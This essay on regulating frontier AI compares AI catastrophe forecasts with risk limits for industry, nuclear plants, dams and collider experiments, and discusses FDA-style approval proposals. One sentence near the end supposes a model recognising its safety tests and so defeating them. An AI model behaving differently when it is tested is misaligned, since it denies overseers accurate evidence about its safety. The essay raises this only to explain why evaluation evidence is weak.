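Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government veto that depends partly on their results. The veto gives companies a reason to do the experiments well. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies had to find out in order to sell them. The same pressure might make AI developers investigate systems they now understand poorly. The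 institute adds that rich technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense, but not a ban on selling the product. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that developers in the drug, nuclear, food and aviation industries usually have to demonstrate safety to outside inspectors, while AI companies mostly govern themselves.

The most detailed of these proposals, *Certified Safe*, borrows its procedure mainly from aircraft certification. Any developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. In the application, the developer would predict the model's abilities and describe the security around it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Once the model passed, the developer would receive a certificate stating how people may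 use it and what monitoring must continue.

An unapproved drug harms nobody while it sits in a company's locked cabinet, but a trained AI model may be dangerous before it is sold, because a foreign government could steal it or the developer could use it internally. The proposal would therefore start the approval process before training. It would cover few models, since only a handful of companies can afford to train them. But even according to the proposal, a threshold based on computing power might catch harmless models, and nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for testing whether a model meets them. Without those, the regulator would have no sound basis for deciding which models to block.

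Carpenter's recent work concentrates on this problem. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how badly it affects patients, but not how often the drug causes it. In *Dark Speculation*, he and his co-authors point out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that make such counting possible. They argue that analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, so they don't know which outcomes to assign probabilities to. The paper takes no position on how governments should regulate AI, but it refers readers to doubts that Carpenter and Ezell raised in 2024 about the feasibility of rules that block models based on test results.

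A second difficulty is that the FDA approves a drug for specific uses, while a general-purpose AI model has millions, many of which its developer has not thought of. A regulator can weigh the benefits of one dose of a drug for one disease, but the same AI ability may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The regulator would probably have to approve the model for some uses and users and rely on the developer to block others.

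To build up the missing list of disasters, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government copy an annual exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury invents a detailed attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could inform any kind of regulation, including approval.

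The exercise would help officials find weaknesses, but insurers would estimate only how much a disaster would cost, and a regulator also needs to know how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* proposes that insurers estimate the likelihood too. They have priced terrorism insurance with few past attacks to go on, but a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less like anything they have paid claims on.

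### The American debate in 2026

The idea of an FDA for AI briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order requiring companies to prove certain AI models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June was much weaker. Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports.

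An analysis in Just Security argues that the order rejected an FDA for AI but started building what one would need by telling agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Those tests address one of the gaps that *Certified Safe* identified, though only for cyberattacks. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials with a veto over AI would probably use it to punish companies they dislike. It considers this danger greater than with drugs because AI models produce speech. A regulator that relied on judgment instead of a fixed limit would be especially open to this abuse, since a company could not show that it had met a set number.

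Some proposals would still make review compulsory. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On December 4, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, published a model law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The ban is stricter than ordinary drug approval, which lets a company try to show that even a very dangerous drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

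## AI estimates converted into regulators' units

Limits for reactors and dams are yearly, while most forecasts of AI catastrophe run to 2100. Comparing the two without converting them exaggerates the gap. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, for example, lists hourly, yearly and lifetime limits on one logarithmic scale. One entry is for American highway bridges, where the target is a failure chance of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or about 1 in 320,000 a year. A 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which covers almost the same span, is 43 times the bridge's lifetime figure. Comparing it with the yearly figure instead gives 3,200 times.

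### From decades to years

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, as long as none has happened yet, and call this yearly hazard h. The chance of getting through T years safely is then e^(−hT). If a forecaster gives a probability p of catastrophe within T years, the chance of getting through safely is also 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

h = −ln(1 − p) / T.

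There are 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. For a 1% estimate,

h = 0.01005 / 74 = 0.000136,

or about 1.4 in 10,000 a year. At such low probabilities, simply dividing p by T gives nearly the same answer. For an estimate of 50%, the correct yearly figure is 39% higher than simple division suggests.

| Estimate | Years covered | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% by 2100 | 74 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
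| 5% by 2100 | 74 | 6.9 in 10,000 |
| 1% within a decade | 10 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 5% within a decade | 10 | 51 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction (0.38%) | 78 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters 2022, catastrophe (2.13%) | 78 | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| Expert panel 2026, catastrophe if progress is slow (2%) | 74 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| Expert panel 2026, catastrophe if progress is rapid (10%) | 74 | 14 in 10,000 |

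Evan Hubinger estimates a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, which is equivalent to more than 1 in 95 a year. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide to judging risks by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts a typical person's yearly risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime. If Hubinger is right, AI has roughly doubled that risk.

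A constant hazard is a reasonable assumption for a dam, which changes slowly, but a doubtful one for AI, because much of the danger may fall in the few years when AI first outperforms people at most tasks. If the whole 1% fell within a five-year transition, the hazard would be about 1 in 500 a year during those years, 15 times the long-run average, and close to zero before and after.

The forecast risk also changes over time. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe imply an annual risk of about 1 in 80,000 until 2030, then about 1 in 2,800 until 2050 and 1 in 3,500 after that. The expert panel's answers for rapid progress imply about 2 in 1,000 a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another.

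A regulator would therefore have to decide whether a developer may average the risk from a few dangerous years over many safe ones. British practice suggests not, because HSE expects standard precautions however short the exposure. A machine with dangerous moving parts needs a guard even if someone runs it only briefly. However, this principle applies to precautions, and HSE's numerical limits are still yearly.

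Rules for rocket launches limit the risk of each launch. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the American limit as 1 in a million for the most endangered member of the public. If the arrival of superintelligence counted as a single launch, a 1% chance of killing everyone would be 10,000 times that limit. If that risk were divided equally among 100 model releases, each release would still be about 100 times over the limit. But a per-launch limit does not cap the total risk, because a company may impose the permitted risk again with each new launch.

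### The risk to one person

Britain's two limits for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, apply to one person's risk of death. The comparable figure for AI is the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe multiplied by the share of people who would die in it.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1% to 5% chance of one by 2100 gives each person a yearly risk of 1.4 to 6.9 in 10,000, about 1.4 to 7 times Britain's upper limit. This gap is much smaller than in popular comparisons, and at 1% a modestly lower forecast would close it.

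If an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, and everyone is equally likely to die, each person's yearly risk is 14 to 69 in a million. This falls between the two British boundaries, where the ALARP duty applies. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could have major chemical accidents, requires an operator in that band to make a case specific to its site, in detail proportionate to the risk. Only operators below the lower boundary may rely on following up-to-date codes and good practice.

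The risk is higher if the same 1% to 5% applies to only the next ten years. It is then 10 to 51 times the British limit if everyone dies, and about one to five times the limit if a tenth of people die.

Real forecasts mix the two cases, since a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it. The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly individual risk of about 0.7 to 2.8 in 10,000, depending on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction. The British limit falls within that range. The 2022 AI experts' forecasts imply a risk of 5 to 16 in 10,000, which is clearly above the limit.

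The British limit is lenient. HSE writes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because it set them for the activities hardest to control and most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to a yearly risk about 200 times higher. It is also nearly twice the risk that British farm and forestry workers, who had chosen their work, faced on the job in 1999–2000, which was about 1 in 13,000.

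Other places are stricter. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), which Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the Federal Railroad Administration, compiles limits from many countries. Hong Kong allows a hazardous installation to impose a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 on any one person outside it, and the Netherlands allows 1 in a million. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is 14 times the Hong Kong limit, 140 times the Dutch limit and 270 times the American nuclear objective for prompt deaths. Belgium has a limit of 1 in 10 million at the edge of areas with vulnerable people, and some other places also protect schools and hospitals more strictly than factories. AI extinction would kill children and hospital patients too, which is a reason to use the stricter figures.

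Like American dam engineers, British regulators are stricter about new risks than existing ones. HSE advises against most sizeable housing developments near chemical plants if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, since refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer. A 1% chance by 2100 that AI kills a tenth of humanity is a risk of about 14 in a million a year for each person. British practice might tolerate that risk from an existing plant, but HSE would advise against most sizeable housing developments that exposed residents to it. Frontier models that nobody has trained yet are new risks, so the stricter figure suits them.

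Public concern can also lead to strict rules when the risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government required commercial providers of certain adventure activities to get licences, even though the historical risk of death was low. Britain normally licenses only activities that could put many people at high risk.

### The risk of everyone dying at once

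Individual limits ignore how many people share a risk, so regulators add societal limits to prevent large accidents, according to *Safety Standards*, part of a TU Delft online textbook. Under Britain's societal limit, the risk of an accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated at more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

To extend this criterion to larger disasters, assume that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The constant in the F–N formula is then 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, and the limit for eight billion deaths is

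F = 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125,

or about 1 in 800 billion a year. In round numbers that is 1 in a trillion. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 exceeds it about 110 million times over, and a 5% chance about 550 million times. With the steeper curve, which has an exponent of 2, the limit is about 1 in 130 billion billion a year.

The same 1% estimate is therefore 1.4 times too high under the individual limit and 110 million times too high under the societal limit. The two ratios differ by a factor of 80 million because only the societal limit caps total expected deaths. A site exactly at that limit may cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one per century, however many people a single accident would kill. A hazard that exposed each of eight billion people to the individual limit, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, would cause 800,000 expected deaths a year.

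The two limits are equal for a hazard that puts exactly 100 people at risk and would kill all of them, because 0.01 / 100 is 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number who would die together widens the gap between the limits by another factor of ten.

### Whether the line can stretch that far

HSE's criterion is based on a single case, the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. In the late twentieth century, officials studied the danger the plants posed to their neighbours. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to eight billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million.

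The criterion also differs in scope from the AI estimates. It limits the risk from one site, while they cover every developer in the world for the rest of the century. A country with 1,000 sites, each exactly at the limit, would be accepting 10 expected deaths a year. This is a valid objection to the comparison, but it explains only part of the gap. Even if AI were allowed the combined risk of a million such sites, a 1% chance of extinction would still be more than 100 times too high.

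A defender of the extension can point out that an exponent of 1, which engineers call "risk neutral", adds no special aversion to large disasters. A flatter line would allow a hazard to cause more deaths on average if it killed the victims all at once. Few people would defend that as a principle, but dam regulators accept something like it in practice. The Bureau of Reclamation's limit stays at 1 in a million a year for any death toll above 1,000.

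The extension supports the claim that a far larger disaster should be far rarer, but 1 in a trillion is not a credible working limit. It corresponds to one event in a period many times the age of the universe, which no developer could demonstrate for any technology. The figure also depends mostly on the slope the analyst picks.

### What existing limits say about a thousand deaths

Ending the comparison at 1,000 deaths, where many regulators' charts also stop or flatten, avoids most of the guesswork. Even there, the limits in the Federal Railroad Administration's survey differ widely.

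| Societal limit | What it covers | Formula | Highest yearly frequency of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 0.1 / N | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | One hazardous installation | 0.001 / N | 1 in a million |
| American standard for liquefied natural gas | One plant | 0.001 / N | 1 in a million |
| Belgium | One installation | 0.01 / N² | 1 in 100 million |
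| Switzerland | One installation, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 0.001 / N² | 1 in a billion |
| Netherlands | One installation | 0.001 / N² | 1 in a billion |

The strictest limits are 100,000 times lower than the loosest. If the British and Dutch formulas were extended to eight billion deaths, they would differ by a factor of 800 billion. Hong Kong and Belgium do not permit accidents that kill more than 1,000 people, whatever their probability. According to the survey, it is hard to prove that a frequency is exactly zero, so many analysts continue the downward-sloping limit line instead of cutting it off. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".

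These limits cover 1,000 deaths *or more*, so they apply to an AI catastrophe without any extension of the line. Even the 1% estimate, which converts to 1.4 in 10,000 a year, is above the loosest limit in the table. It exceeds Hong Kong's limit by a factor of 140 and the Dutch one by a factor of 140,000. This comparison understates the gap, because it treats the deaths of at least 800 million people as no worse than the deaths of 1,000.

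Whether an estimate falls within the regulator's limit depends on the death toll for which the limit is set. HSE's published criterion for 50 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% estimate converts to about 1 in 7,400 a year, which is within that limit, while a 5% estimate exceeds it by a factor of 3.5.

The comparison also depends on whether a limit covers one developer or all of them. If ten AI developers each contributed an equal share of the 1% risk, each would be well below the British transport limit but still 14 times above Hong Kong's. Individual limits raise the same question, since Koessler and colleagues quote Britain's nuclear limit per plant-year, which covers the risk from one plant. But a regulator that gave each developer a separate allowance would let the total risk rise with every new entrant.

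### What American courts and agencies have treated as significant

American regulation of cancer-causing chemicals provides two more checks. Both are based on the risk from long exposure, often over a lifetime, so a forecast for 2100 needs little conversion.

The legal benchmark comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, but had no estimate of how many lives this would save. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. Industry witnesses testified that existing exposure would kill at most two of 30,000 workers every six years, or about 1 in 90,000 a year.

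The Court ruled against OSHA. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency first had to show that benzene posed a "significant" risk at existing levels. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he wrote, clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant and act to reduce it.

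If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% to 5% chance of it by 2100 would be 10 to 50 times Stevens's higher example of 1 in 1,000. If it killed a tenth of humanity, each person's chance of being killed would be 1 to 5 in 1,000, so even the lowest estimate would match that example.

The U.S. Supreme Court added that the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA had to show, on substantial evidence, that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not have to calculate an exact probability, wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty. Applied to AI, the test would mean persuading a court that the chance of catastrophe is probably large enough to matter, which is much easier than showing that a catastrophe is probable.

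The ruling interpreted one workplace safety law and does not govern AI. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes put the burden of proof on industry for toxic substances, and it could do so again. Legal Planet's *Climate change versus the benzene case* (2009) criticises the ruling for demanding numbers that the law did not require. It argues that if courts made the same demand about climate change, agencies would have to either do nothing or overstate their certainty. An AI regulator would find that choice harder because its evidence is weaker.

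Past agency decisions provide a second check. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens. Agencies always acted when members of the public faced an estimated lifetime cancer risk above 4 in 1,000. With one exception, they took no action to reduce risks below 1 in a million. Sadowitz and Graham (1995), describing the review, noted that population size and the cost of control played varying roles in decisions between those two levels.

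Agencies tolerated less individual risk when more people were exposed, which makes the AI comparison much stricter. When a chemical threatened few people, they sometimes left fairly high individual risks alone. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, partly because the emissions would cause so few deaths. When an exposure covered the whole American population, agencies always acted on lifetime risks above about 3 in 10,000. The AI estimates exceed that level by a factor of 33 to 170 if everyone dies, and by a factor of 3 to 17 if a tenth of people do.

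Cost mattered only in the middle range, where agencies regulated if saving a life cost less than $2 million, in the money of the time, but not otherwise. Above the higher level, they regulated whatever the cost. Nearly all the decisions behind these levels date from the Reagan administration, which was not eager to regulate.

Agencies used high-end estimates for the most exposed person, which tend to overstate the danger. The official figure for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but the FDA said the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1,200. AI surveys usually report medians, so using the same kind of estimate for both would probably widen the gap between the AI and agency figures. But Travis and colleagues recorded only whether an agency acted, and some of those actions were modest. Their review supports regulating a risk of this size but cannot show how strict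 the rules should be.

### The comparisons side by side

The table shows how many times an estimate of 1% or 5% by 2100 exceeds each benchmark. A figure below 1 means the estimate meets the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Level | Assumed deaths | 1% by 2100 | 5% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | Everyone | 1.4 | 7 |
| British upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth | 0.14 | 0.7 |
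| HSE advice on new housing | 10 in a million a year | A tenth | 1.4 | 7 |
| Hong Kong limit for one person | 1 in 100,000 a year | Everyone | 14 | 69 |
| Dutch limit for one person | 1 in a million a year | Everyone | 140 | 690 |
| American nuclear objective, prompt death | 1 in 2 million a year | Everyone | 270 | 1,400 |
| American launch limit for one person, AI as a single launch | 1 in a million per launch | Everyone | 10,000 | 50,000 |
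| British societal criterion, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | A tenth or more | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| British dangerous goods limit, 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth or more | 1.4 | 7 |
| Reclamation dam guideline, 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in a million a year | A tenth or more | 140 | 690 |
| Dutch societal limit, 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in a billion a year | A tenth or more | 140,000 | 690,000 |
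| British societal criterion extended, exponent 1 | 1 in 800 billion a year | Everyone | 110 million | 550 million |
| British societal criterion extended, exponent 2 | 1 in 130 billion billion a year | Everyone | 17 million billion | 89 million billion |
| Benzene ruling, example of a significant risk | 1 in 1,000 from regular exposure | Everyone | 10 | 50 |
| Benzene ruling, example of a significant risk | 1 in 1,000 from regular exposure | A tenth | 1 | 5 |
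| Carcinogens, level at which agencies always acted | 3 in 10,000 over a lifetime | Everyone | 33 | 170 |
| Carcinogens, level at which agencies always acted | 3 in 10,000 over a lifetime | A tenth | 3 | 17 |

A sceptic who counts only extinction and trusts the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would put the yearly risk at about 0.5 in 10,000. That is half the British limit for one person, so the ALARP duty would apply instead of a prohibition. But the same estimate is about five times Hong Kong's limit, nearly four times Stevens's example of a significant risk, and 13 times the level at which American agencies always acted on a carcinogen.

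## Limits proposed for risks to all of humanity

Regulators set their societal risk limits for accidents that kill tens or thousands of people. If those limits were extended to eight billion deaths, nobody could show that an activity met them. A few scientists have proposed limits for disasters that would kill everyone, usually because work in their own field seemed capable of causing one. No regulator enforces any of these proposals.

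### Compton's three in a million

During the Second World War, some physicists building the atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei in the air and set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't test this safely, because the test itself could have killed everyone. Edward Teller and two colleagues calculated that such a reaction would not sustain itself, although they thought their argument was complex enough to need further work.

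In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories. He told her that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Compton said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that his limit equalled about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

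Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and called ignition "simply impossible". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000 and heard through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent (2003) adds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no probability can be derived from the report by Teller and his colleagues. But Compton apparently never corrected the interview in the three years he lived after it, so Kent infers that Compton did consider three in a million roughly the highest risk he could accept.

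The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it suggests how much risk one senior scientist would tolerate in a war against Nazi Germany. A 1% chance of extinction from AI is about 3,300 times higher. Neither figure is an annual rate, so they can be compared directly. Bethe could dismiss the question of probability because he had a physical reason why ignition could not happen, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

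### What the collider reviews bounded

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. After press reports that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to review the danger. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a separate analysis.

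Both groups concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain an extra kind of quark. If a negatively charged strangelet could exist and last long enough, it might fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and convert the whole planet. Theory suggested that collisions would never produce one. The groups also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, so the Brookhaven committee used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the collider's risk. The CERN group made a similar calculation from the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets absorbed into new stars would destroy those stars.

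| Review and assumptions | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| CERN, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. Some are also weak. If the risk had been as high as Brookhaven's most cautious bound, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes Kent's further objection that the committee treated iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, as nearly as good a test as gold nuclei, which are more than three times as heavy.

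The physicists had no agreed limit to compare their bounds with. The Brookhaven committee's first draft said that bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable, but maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves. The CERN group wrote that the Brookhaven collider could safely run for 500 million years. At the group's own bound, the expected number of catastrophes in that time would be one. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the collider partly based on the first Brookhaven draft, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision.

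### Kent's limit

Kent objected to CERN's main bound by multiplying it by the world's population, then about six billion, to get 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would allow a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that a risk with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called this multiplication "absurd".

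For a limit of his own, Kent started from British guidelines on nuclear waste sites. These told operators to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million, and he assumed that a typical accident would kill about five of them. A hazard that could kill six billion should be rarer in proportion:

1/1,000,000 × 5/6,000,000,000 = 1/1,200,000,000,000,000 a year.

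Kent rounded this to 1 in a quadrillion (a million billion) and said an acceptable risk should be well below it. He then included people not yet born. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times his earlier count. This lowers the limit to 1 in 10 billion trillion a year, though he conceded that counting future people was controversial.

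A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 140 billion times Kent's first limit. That limit is roughly a thousand times stricter than one extended from Britain's criterion for industrial sites. Both assume that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to deaths, but Kent started with a stricter rule. His calculation is good evidence that the collider physicists had been careless about what counts as a small risk, though the exact limit depends heavily on the precedent he chose.

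Kent accepted part of the objection that he had ignored benefits. Basic research has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, which might justify a risk above 1 in a quadrillion. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who might accept a much higher risk from AI, up to 2%, if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2% risk equals about 160 million expected deaths.

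Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. The test would also do little to help AI developers, because a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to a yearly risk about 140,000 times the limit.

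Kent's procedural advice does not depend on any of these numbers. He wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in it.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Very low limits raise another problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out formally. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

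P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

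A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Physicists make serious errors too. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. CERN's strangelet bound depended on about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 0.3%, far more than the risk the group calculated.

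In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the collider argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years. Some physicists have still quoted far lower probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a leading safety study of CERN's next collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of a risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

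This correction hardly affects a 1% estimate of AI risk, since the chance of a flaw matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. It would matter a great deal to a developer trying to prove that a model met a very strict limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100 million a year, and the chance of extinction would be 1% a year if the developer's safety case had a serious flaw. The regulator would then need to be sure that the chance of such a flaw was below 1 in a million.

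One argument could hardly justify that much confidence, but several independent ones might. Mangano's study first argued that any black holes would evaporate. It then argued that any that did not evaporate would keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Finally, it showed that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. For AI, two safety arguments that relied on the same tests would not be independent, because both could fail if a model recognised the tests.

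### Russell's limit and his ratio

The best-known limit proposed for AI itself comes from Stuart Russell, whom Whitworth (2025) quotes in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

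Both steps in Russell's derivation are open to doubt. He started with a meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year, which makes his limit a thousand times stricter than if he had used the American benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year. At a conference in Munich he used 1 in a million instead. He then required extinction to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown. This makes the limit looser, because extinction would kill about two million times as many people as the 4,000 that Chernobyl may eventually kill. It is better to treat the limit as a judgement about what risk would be tolerable. The limit happens to be close to the asteroid test.

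Price (2023), a philosopher, suggested a similar number from aviation in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He estimated that there is one serious accident per 10 million flights and offered that rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. He considered the objection that a rule against tiny risks would forbid almost everything, but replied that experts' estimates of AI risk are far from tiny.

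The time units in Russell's ratio need checking because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a time span. Russell did not say in Whitworth's interview which estimate of AI risk he had divided by his limit. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would give exactly his range. If that risk is yearly, it equals about 1% over a decade or 7% by 2100. The ratio is therefore plausible only to someone who thinks the danger is close or who is more worried than most sceptics.

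The Munich version of Russell's comparison mixes a yearly limit with a risk that is not yearly. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell compared a limit of 1 in 100 million with the one-in-ten risk that some chief executives acknowledge, and said that the world was off by a factor of 10 million. In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell describes such figures as the chance of extinction *if* companies succeed in building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Spread over the years to 2100, a 10% risk is about 140,000 times the yearly limit, or roughly one-seventieth of the factor he claimed.

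| Estimate of extinction from AI | Yearly probability | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters 2022 (0.38% by 2100) | 0.5 in 10,000 | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 1% by 2100 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| 5% by 2100 | 6.9 in 10,000 | 69,000 | 690,000 |
| 1% within a decade | 10 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10% by 2100 | 14 in 10,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
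| 10% within a decade | 105 in 10,000 | 1.1 million | 11 million |

Russell could answer that a yearly average is the wrong measure. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, notes that some risks are better treated as the risk from a one-time event, such as the creation of a particular technology. If the whole 10% risk fell in a single year, the factor of 10 million would be right for that year. But even the superforecasters' yearly average is thousands of times above Russell's limit, so a sceptic has to dispute the limit itself, not just the arithmetic.

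### Dangers that governments already tolerate

The obvious objection is that governments tolerate other threats to humanity without any such limit. Nine countries hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and no law caps the yearly chance that they will use them. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9%, about four times their estimate for AI, so they evidently thought most of the danger came from other causes.

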